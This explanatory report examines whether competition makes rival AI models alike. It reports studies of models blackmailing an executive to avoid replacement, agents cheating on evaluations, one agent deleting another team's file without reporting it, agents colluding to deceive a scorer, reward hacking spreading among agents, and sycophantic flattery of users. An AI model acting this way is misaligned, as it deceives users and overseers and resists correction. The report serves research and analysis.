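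The newest models in Kim and colleagues' CV experiment, including GPT-4o mini and an October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in the second half of 2024. Newer evidence is more limited. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, a December 2025 benchmark by Song and colleagues, tested leading models on research problems in biology, chemistry, materials and physics, and found systematic weaknesses shared by different companies' models. This shows that the problem persisted a year later, but a shared weakness is a looser similarity than a shared wrong answer, because two models can fail at the same type of problem in different ways. Repeating the older studies on the same tests would not help much, since the best models now make so few real mistakes on them that flawed questions would account for most of the apparent errors.

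### When one model checks another

Shared mistakes matter most when people rely on a second model to catch the errors of the first. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5 7B.

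Developers also use models as judges in training, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model being trained will tend to approve that mistake, so it could persist through training. It could also spread to a competitor's model trained with the same judge.

Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated hiring. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to its model. If 20 employers had chosen independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections were presumably correct, but applying to an employer that used a different developer's model gave rejected applicants much less of a second chance than one might expect.

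### Misconduct in staged scenarios

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers in the same invented scenarios. In the best-known scenario, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the scenario, and in an adapted version it blackmailed the executive in 9%.

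These figures made rival models look similarly dangerous, but the researchers had adjusted the scenario until it produced misconduct. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) explains why that makes the results hard to interpret. A model might blackmail someone because it has a general tendency to protect itself, or because a sufficiently contrived prompt can lead it to do almost anything. If the second explanation is right, the models share a susceptibility to contrived prompts rather than a general tendency to protect themselves.

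Järviniemi and colleagues, at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested 23 models in 11 scenarios. In one, an assistant could hide a message recommending that the company stop using it. The first versions of the scenarios typically produced no misconduct, so these researchers too had to change them. They tested each change on randomly chosen models and settings to avoid tailoring the scenarios to one result. They then varied 12 features independently over more than 600,000 runs.

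Six of the features were strategic, meaning they affected whether misconduct would serve the model's goals, such as a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goals and people's. The other six included the date and whether the instructions warned against misbehaviour. The two groups predicted misconduct about equally well, and the strategic features were no more or less important in more capable models. The most consistent trend was that more capable models were more sensitive to conflicts between goals, although the models varied a lot. These results give little support to Hendrycks's prediction that selection would make models more deceptive over time, but the tests compared models by capability and did not examine the effects of competition.

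### How often agents cheat

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters while obeying rules about what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for the five models ranging from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI considers these minimum figures because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

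The models also cheated in different ways. OpenAI's mostly attacked systems outside the task or searched the internet for solutions, while Anthropic's more often got around the restrictions of their test environment. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI concludes that the details of each model's training substantially influence cheating.

A broader test found cheating in models from even more developers. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, and all but one of the models cheated when the instructions did not forbid it. The models cheated on 37.1% of the tasks they appeared to pass. Explicit prohibitions and threats of failure cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four of the models worse.

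In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines figures from both sources.

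| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly eight times as often as Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A model's developer is therefore a rather weak predictor of how often it will cheat.

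The exact order is less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate may be close to that of OpenAI's best models. The gap between Grok 4.7 and those OpenAI models is too large for any plausible margin of error to explain. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

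A low cheating rate doesn't mean a model is generally safer. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to these attacks, even though they cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The tracker's results come from one period, so they can't show whether cheating rates have converged. If Opus 5.5 is typical of newer models, the rates at OpenAI and Anthropic may be falling towards zero together. But that would widen their gap with xAI, unless xAI's rate is falling too.

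Shared training methods can explain why cheating is so common. All the leading developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program checks, and any check with a loophole can reward a model for exploiting it. Some ways of cheating may recur because a test has only so many loopholes. But how often a particular model cheats seems to depend more on how carefully its developer closes the loopholes and trains against cheating than on either of these factors.

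The results fit poorly with a simple version of the market-selection view. If competition forced developers to accept the same amount of cheating, similar agents from different companies should cheat at similar rates. Hendrycks could answer that he expects the most cheating where customers check least. Gray Swan's test can't show whether that's true, because it gives every model the same scenarios and doesn't vary how closely anyone checks the work. A better test would compare how often the same model cheats when customers inspect its work and when they don't.

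Distillation has not made cheating rates equal either. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), models from Moonshot, Nvidia and Z.ai were among the worst, and the four open-weight models tested cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. If Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, its model did not acquire the low cheating rate of the newest Claude models. That isn't strong evidence against distillation, because Moonshot would have had to use earlier versions of Claude, which may have cheated more. Examples of good answers also don't necessarily teach a model what to do when it can't find one.

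Cheating rates measured on agents working alone may not apply to teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among those with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

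Cheating can therefore spread between agents without any further training. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board and looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, according to Faisal. If agents from several developers shared a workspace, one that cheated often might lead the others to cheat at a rate closer to its own. Comparisons of models in isolation would miss this convergence.

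### Flattery

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is also common across developers' models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared how 11 models and people responded to users who described something they had done. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone.

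Models differ more on some tests than on others. *SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from three companies would change their answers to mathematical and medical questions when challenged. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in about 62% of cases and GPT-4o in about 57%, with Claude in between. But roughly three-quarters of all the changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov and colleagues, 2025) avoids that ambiguity. The researchers altered theorems from recent mathematics competitions to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 went along with the false theorem in 29% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.1 in about 70%. The two models were released in the same month, so a difference in age does not explain the gap. However, a model that is worse at math is less likely to notice that a theorem is false, so in some cases DeepSeek may have missed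 the error rather than flattered the user.

All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier. Gray Swan now measures sycophancy too, and reports a rate of 17.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. This rate can't be compared with the earlier ones because the older tests used different tasks, but it shows that sycophancy has not disappeared from new models.

Models can flatter users even when their usual manner isn't flattering. The nine models that Krishna and colleagues tested in early 2026 all ranked "sycophantic" among the traits they were least likely to choose. But a model can approve of a bad decision in a dry, methodical tone, and users may find that harder to recognise as flattery than gushing praise. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained about its flattery, but that flattery was unusually obvious.

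Two of the explanations predict widespread flattery. If users prefer models that agree with them, market selection should make such models common. If developers train on the judgements of people who like agreement, this shared method will have the same effect, even if customers would rather hear the truth. Cheng and colleagues found that models endorsed users' actions more often than people did, so the human writing in the training data is a less likely cause of the excess. To tell whether selection or shared training methods caused it, researchers would need to know whether people who like a flattering answer also keep using, and paying for, the model that gave it.

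## Whether buyers and users reward particular traits

People appear to like flattery. In two experiments with about 1,600 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. But participants did not have to act on what they said. OpenAI has observed real customers choosing between a more flattering model and a less flattering one, and has reported the results.

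### The flattering update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, and OpenAI adjusted its personality several times without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April 2025 update. During reinforcement learning, the company scores each answer with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

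The company then ran A/B tests of the candidates on a small number of users, comparing how people responded to each version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*) that testers preferred a version staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to praise people and keep them talking. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery that could have settled the disagreement, and the company released HH because testers liked it.

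OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

User demand influenced this episode through the feedback buttons and again through the A/B test. But OpenAI's engineers decided how much weight to give the buttons in training, and its managers decided to trust the test over their own staff. If the engineers had given the buttons less weight, the same users would have got a less flattering model.

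The A/B test is better evidence than most because it recorded what people did. But it can't isolate the effect of flattery, because HH differed from the other candidates in several ways, including changes meant to improve its science and coding. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters say how much more often people returned to HH.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That suggests people enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later, but three days was too short to find out. OpenAI withdrew the update because of complaints, before it could have lost many customers, and people who complain loudly may not be typical of the chatbot's hundreds of millions of users.

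The restored version, from late March, was flattering too. Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates, which included this one, had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a trait spreads because organisms inherit it along with a useful one. Some of GPT-4o's flattery lasted into the summer because it came with useful gains, whether or not customers were rewarding it.

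### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ordinary accounts. Willison (2025) noted that there was no deprecation period. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Altman soon promised to bring the model back for subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By August 12, all paying users could select it, according to VentureBeat.

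Users objected to losing GPT-4o for several reasons, and demand for a warm persona seems to be only one of them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, from only 381 X accounts, in the first nine days of the backlash. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and others objected to losing the choice. Some of the anger was probably about familiarity, since people who have spent a year learning a tool's habits may resent losing it even if the tool is curt.

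Users may also misidentify the trait they miss. They described GPT-4o's successors as cold and soulless, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, concludes that empathy did not change between them. If that is right, a developer that responded by adding sympathetic phrases would be fixing the wrong trait.

OpenAI nonetheless treated the reaction as a commercial problem. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told employees the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Managers under pressure from rivals reconsidered a restraint they had introduced for safety, which is close to what Hendrycks predicted. The episode shows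 that they believed a warmer chatbot would bring users back, but not whether it would.

The final retirement went the other way. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier style and adjust the model's warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. (The default GPT-5.1 was still much less poetic than GPT-4o in the tests by Krishna and colleagues.)

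That 0.1% understates the demand for GPT-4o. OpenAI counted all users, but only paying users could select the model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Wu (2026) also notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that by late September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even if the user had picked GPT-4o. People who wanted GPT-4o for those conversations had less reason to keep choosing it.

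Even 2% would be a small minority, however, and most people had moved on to the default. OpenAI could refuse the minority without losing much, and it did so despite a long campaign, from which Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026. It discontinued the persona that had inspired more public devotion than any other chatbot. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication fits this well, since a breeder can also discontinue a line that some customers love.

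### Models trained to win approval

Companies rarely let outsiders run tests on their customers, so researchers have simulated customers instead. El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to compete for customers, voters and attention on social media in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 examples for training and another 1,024 for testing.

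For each example, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom read both messages and chose one. In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the message the majority preferred. In the second, it also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version, and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table shows results for the second method.

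| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Harmful content checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
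| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The researchers also checked for populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

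The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14.0% rise is relative, and in absolute terms it was about one extra misleading pitch in every 300.

In two exceptions, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40% although its pitches sold almost no better than before, and Llama's disinformation fell as its posts won more attention. If audiences rewarded deception, it should have risen with success in both cases. Training a model on the messages of its own that audiences preferred may make it less truthful even when the falsehoods don't help it win them over. Pilgrim and colleagues included a population with random removals in their market simulation to show how much changed without selection. Training El and Zou's models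 on randomly chosen messages would provide a similar check.

People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). That is well beyond chance, so the gain was not limited to simulated shoppers. But the researchers only asked people which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Nobody bought anything or learned later that the claim about silicone was made up. In a real market, returns and bad reviews might hurt a seller whose pitch won the first sale. The experiment is more like training on thumbs-up ratings than like a market with repeat customers.

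### Tuning for a public vote

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by votes between anonymous answers, measures something closer to real approval. Developers care about its rankings because journalists and investors read them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 243 models and about 2 million votes, found that developers also have several ways to improve their position.

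The simplest way for a developer to raise its leaderboard score is to enter many private versions of a model, as Meta did with 27 before Llama 4, and publish only the best result. This can work even if the versions are equally good, just as Alchian's coin-tossers seem skilled because only the lucky ones remain. If random error gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

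Developers can also train on what voters ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures that contained different amounts of Arena data. When the share rose from nothing to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena rankings, went from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tests. So the voters' taste is a separate target from general ability, and a developer with plenty of votes to train on can aim at it. Google's and OpenAI's models had each received about a fifth of all the Arena data. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with both companies and had complained to the site about its own treatment.)

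Voters' preferences depend partly on style. In August 2024 the site's organisers adjusted the rankings for length and formatting, and found that length mattered most. In the adjusted rankings, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Some models had evidently been winning votes with longer, more heavily formatted answers.

If developers were all following these votes, their models' answers should have become more alike in both length and layout. The open-weight models that Qiu and colleagues tracked became more alike in their use of lists, but their answers diverged in length. That divergence counts against the idea that public votes drive style, though the test is weak because the models came from only a few developers.

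Winning votes also does not guarantee customers. The version of Llama 4 that placed second in April 2025 was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it gave long answers full of emojis. When the organisers ranked the version that people could download, it placed around 32nd. Many programmers were disappointed with Llama 4 despite its early ranking.

### Usage and revenue

Evidence from the whole market should be the most relevant, but analysts disagree about each company's share. Reuters and Apptopia, a firm that estimates app use, give the following figures for January 2025 and January 2026.

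| Chatbot | Reuters | Apptopia |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.9% to 52.9% | 69.1% to 45.3% |
| Gemini | 17.3% to 29.4% | 14.7% to 25.2% |
| Grok | 1.9% to 17.8% | 15.2% in January 2026 |

Both columns rest on Apptopia's data. The shares in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) add up to 100%, so they probably cover only these three apps, whereas those in Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) leave room for others. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reported that, by a different measure, ChatGPT first fell below half of the market in June. In September, it had over 81% of sessions across six chatbots, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). A person who opens Gemini once a day and ChatGPT ten times counts equally for both in the June measure, but counts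 ten times as much for ChatGPT when sessions are measured.

Grok has an unusual persona, but the public data don't separate that persona's appeal from other reasons people use the chatbot. Grok's share in Apptopia's data rose sharply while governments were investigating it for producing sexualised images of real people. An analyst told Reuters that the main reason for the rise was probably promotion on X, Musk's social network, which puts Grok in its navigation bar and includes it in some subscriptions. Some people may also have come for images that other chatbots refused to make. By December 2026, Grok's growth had largely stalled while Gemini and Claude were gaining, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026).

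Revenue figures have the same weakness. Wu cites estimates that ChatGPT's mobile app revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. But the announcement also introduced new abilities and drew a lot of publicity. Few buyers could yet have known what the model was like to talk to, and most of the updates to its personality came later.

The clearest sudden movement of customers was mainly a reaction to companies' conduct rather than to how any model behaves. In late February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen safeguards on military use of Claude, and OpenAI made its own deal with the department. On February 28 US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the previous day, as Lee (2026) reported for the app analysts Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Claude became the most downloaded app in the country that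 day. So users will sometimes act on something other than capability and price, but the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

None of these figures links a model's persona, honesty or flattery to the money its developer earns. Developers are better placed to find such a link because they can randomly give similar users different versions at the same price and see who stays, as OpenAI briefly did with HH. Without such results from several developers, the claim that buyers selected for a shared manner rests mostly on what people say they like.

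### When being different pays

Competition can also lead rival developers to make their models more different. In *Differentiation and personality in AI models*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that developers have deliberately given their models different characters. He borrows the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's term "schismogenesis", which describes how groups in contact with one another become more different. In his account, OpenAI set the pattern for the careful, accommodating assistant, Anthropic emphasised values and caution, and Musk built Grok to oppose both. O'Reilly thinks that when every company's models are about equally capable, a distinct position may be the main thing left to compete on.

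The companies do advertise such differences. In 2023 xAI said Grok had a rebellious streak and advised people who hate humour not to use it. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it trained Claude to be curious and open-minded, but it presented this as part of making the model safe and warned against seeing character as merely a product feature. O'Reilly agrees that Anthropic and xAI first made their choices for cultural reasons. If so, the market did not create the differences, although it may have allowed them to last. He also says that when testers found Grok's politics left of centre, Musk promised to change them, and that later versions matched Musk's posts. Those changes followed the owner's preference, and there is no sign that customers asked for them.

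The products also differ less than advertised. A chatbot can have unusual politics and still give conventional answers to simple requests, such as "oak" when asked to name a tree. In Parikh's census, Grok's one-word answers became more conventional between versions 4.20 and 4.7. O'Reilly himself finds that Claude Code and Codex "feel like siblings".

Economists' standard model of when rivals crowd together and when they spread out comes from Harold Hotelling's 1929 article, *Stability in Competition*. Two sellers choose where to stand on a street with customers spread evenly along it, and each customer buys from the seller with the lowest combined price and travel cost. The street can also represent a trait, such as a chatbot's warmth, with each customer located at the level they like best. Hotelling argued that a seller that moves towards the other keeps the customers behind it and gains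 some of those in between, so both end up near the middle.

In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont, Jean Jaskold Gabszewicz and Jacques-François Thisse found a mistake in this argument. When the sellers stand close together, either can take the whole market by charging slightly less, so the prices that Hotelling calculated aren't stable. If the sellers are equally far from their own ends of the street, those prices are stable only when that distance is at most a quarter of the street's length.

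The three economists then assumed that the trouble of a poor match grows with the square of the distance. In that case stable prices always exist. On a street of length 1, with no production costs, the first seller charges

price = t(1 − a − b)(1 + (a − b)/3)

where a and b are the first and second sellers' distances from their own ends, and t is how much customers mind a poor match. At opposite ends, both charge t and get half of the customers, so each earns 0.5t. If the first seller moves a quarter of the way along the street, it gets 54% of the customers, but closer competition cuts its price to about 0.81t and its profit to 0.44t. Each seller therefore does better by staying at its own end.

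The result depends on the sellers competing on price. If prices are fixed, two sellers both move to the middle, as Hotelling expected. Consumer chatbots are fairly close to this case, since most people use them for free and the standard subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all cost about $20 a month in 2025. That gives developers a reason to choose a default manner that offends few people. Companies that buy access for their own software compare prices more carefully, so developers have more reason to specialise there, as Anthropic has in coding.

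More than two companies sell chatbots, which complicates the prediction. If prices are fixed, three sellers on a line never settle, because whichever one is between the other two moves outside them. Four sellers settle in two pairs, one pair a quarter of the way from each end. Competition could therefore produce a few clusters of similar models instead of one.

Developers also have less reason to differ when customers find it hard to leave. O'Reilly easily moved a fine-tuning project from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when his Claude allowance ran out, but he doubts that he could move everything Claude has learned about his work. If most users are in that position, few will switch over a small difference in price, so a developer can copy a rival's manner without starting a price war. A company can also appeal to users with different tastes by offering a menu of personalities, like ChatGPT's,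 which leaves little advantage for a rival that offers only a friendlier tone.

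## What similarity can show about its cause

Customers' choices, copying and the limits of the task can all make rival models alike, and most of the similarities researchers have measured fit more than one of these causes. Biologists have long faced the same problem, because two species can also share a trait for different reasons.

### Shared by descent or evolved separately

A human hand, a bat's wing and a porpoise's fin contain the same framework of bones because all three animals inherited it from a common ancestor. Whales and fish have similar outlines because a streamlined shape helps an animal swim, and whales, which descend from land mammals, evolved theirs separately. Biologists reserve the term "convergent evolution" for similarities that evolved separately. AI researchers use "converge" more loosely, for models that have become more alike for any reason, including copying.

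Traits that evolved separately are better evidence of selection than traits inherited from a common ancestor. If several unrelated groups of animals evolve the same shape, the shape probably helps them. If 20 species inherited a trait from one ancestor, the trait arose only once, so the number of species adds little evidence that it is useful. Similarly, if ten developers' models all learned a polite manner from ChatGPT's answers, they are not ten independent pieces of evidence that politeness sells. An inherited trait can still be useful, as hands are, so proof that developers copied a trait would not show that customers dislike it.

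PhyloLM is a method for inferring family trees of language models, much as biologists infer them from DNA. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), it treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as the model's variant of that gene, then calculates a standard genetic distance between models. But the method infers descent from similar outputs, so by itself it can't show that descent is the reason the outputs are similar. With chat models, those four characters are also mostly the opening of a reply, which post-training can easily change.

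### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented data on marriage and descent in about 350 societies. He thought the data showed that societies generally shifted from tracing descent through the mother to tracing it through the father as they became more complex. Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have borrowed their customs from one another or inherited them from common ancestors. If so, Tylor had far fewer than 350 independent cases. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes the same problem in linguistics, where languages can be similar because of shared ancestry or contact.

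Someone who finds the same trait in ten developers' models and counts ten confirmations of the market-selection view makes Tylor's mistake. A formula from survey statistics shows how much it can matter:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of cases and r is the average correlation between them. Ten developers with an average correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent cases. Adding more developers barely helps, because the number of independent cases can never exceed 1/r. At the same correlation, a thousand developers would count as slightly fewer than two.

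The 0.5 is only an illustration, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies acting as judges. The models were asked how pairs of sentences were logically related, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

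In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If every pair had been correlated at only 0.34, the 21 judges would still have been equivalent to just 2.7 independent ones.

We can't tell from these results how many independent developers there are. Two models can make the same error because a question is misleading, even if their developers have nothing in common. To address Galton's problem, r would have to measure how far developers relied on the same text, suppliers and methods, or on one another's outputs, and nobody has measured this.

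### Two ways for an average to change

Convergence is a change over time, and an equation that George Price published in 1970 splits any change in an average trait into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Let qᵢ be developer i's market share and zᵢ the level of some trait in its models. The average level that customers encounter is:

z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ

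At a later date the shares are qᵢ′ and the trait levels are zᵢ′, so the average has changed by Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢ′zᵢ gives:

Δz̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The first sum is selection, the effect of customers moving between developers whose models stay the same. The second is the effect of changes within each developer's models. Biologists write wᵢ for qᵢ′/qᵢ, the growth of each line, which they call its fitness. Because the shares always add up to 1, the average of w is 1, and the equation takes its usual form:

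Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Cov(w, z) is the covariance between growth and the trait. It is positive if developers whose models have more of the trait tend to gain share. E is an average weighted by the original shares.

Suppose the trait is the proportion of answers that open with praise for the user. The table shows invented figures for each developer's market share, followed by its trait level.

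| | At the start | If only shares change | If only models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.38 |
| Developer B | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5 |
| Developer C | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Average trait | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap between A and C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.42 |

The average can rise to 0.50 because customers move from A to C, which leaves the three developers' models as different as before. It can also rise to 0.50 because A and B make their models praise users more, in which case the models have converged.

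So customers who switch developers can't make the surviving developers' models more alike. That happens only if at least some of those developers change their models. The range can narrow when a developer fails. If A closed, the largest gap would fall to 0.4, but neither B nor C would have changed. This could look like convergence among the survivors in a study that compares whichever developers are active at each date.

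Competition may still be why the surviving developers change. A's managers might add praise because they see C gaining customers, much as OpenAI's managers declared a "Code Orange" when they thought its safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. In Price's equation, such a change counts as one within a developer, whatever the motive. A small selection term would therefore leave open whether competition mattered, but it would show that any effect it had came mainly through managers' decisions.

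In one real case, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went from having none of the five common agent features in August 2024 to having all five by late 2025. Because none of them had any of the features at the start, customers could not choose between them on that basis. Measured over the whole period, the change therefore occurred entirely within developers. Measured over shorter intervals, selection by customers could explain a little of the change, because Anthropic had the protocol four months before OpenAI did, and any market share it gained in those months would count as selection.

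Even large movements of customers have a limited effect on the average. ChatGPT's share fell by 28 percentage points in the year to January 2026, according to figures from Reuters. If no model had changed, and every rival's models had scored 0.4 higher than ChatGPT on a trait measured from 0 to 1, this shift would have raised the average by only about 0.11.

### What the equation leaves open

The split between the two parts is partly a convention. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) explains that the standard form first changes the shares while holding the trait levels constant, then measures the change in trait levels at the new shares. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) describes an alternative that measures the change in trait levels without weighting it by fitness. Suppose both changes in the example happen at once, raising the average by 0.204. The standard form assigns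 0.12 to selection and 0.084 to change within developers, while the alternative swaps the two numbers. A claim that selection caused most of a change can therefore depend on which form is used.

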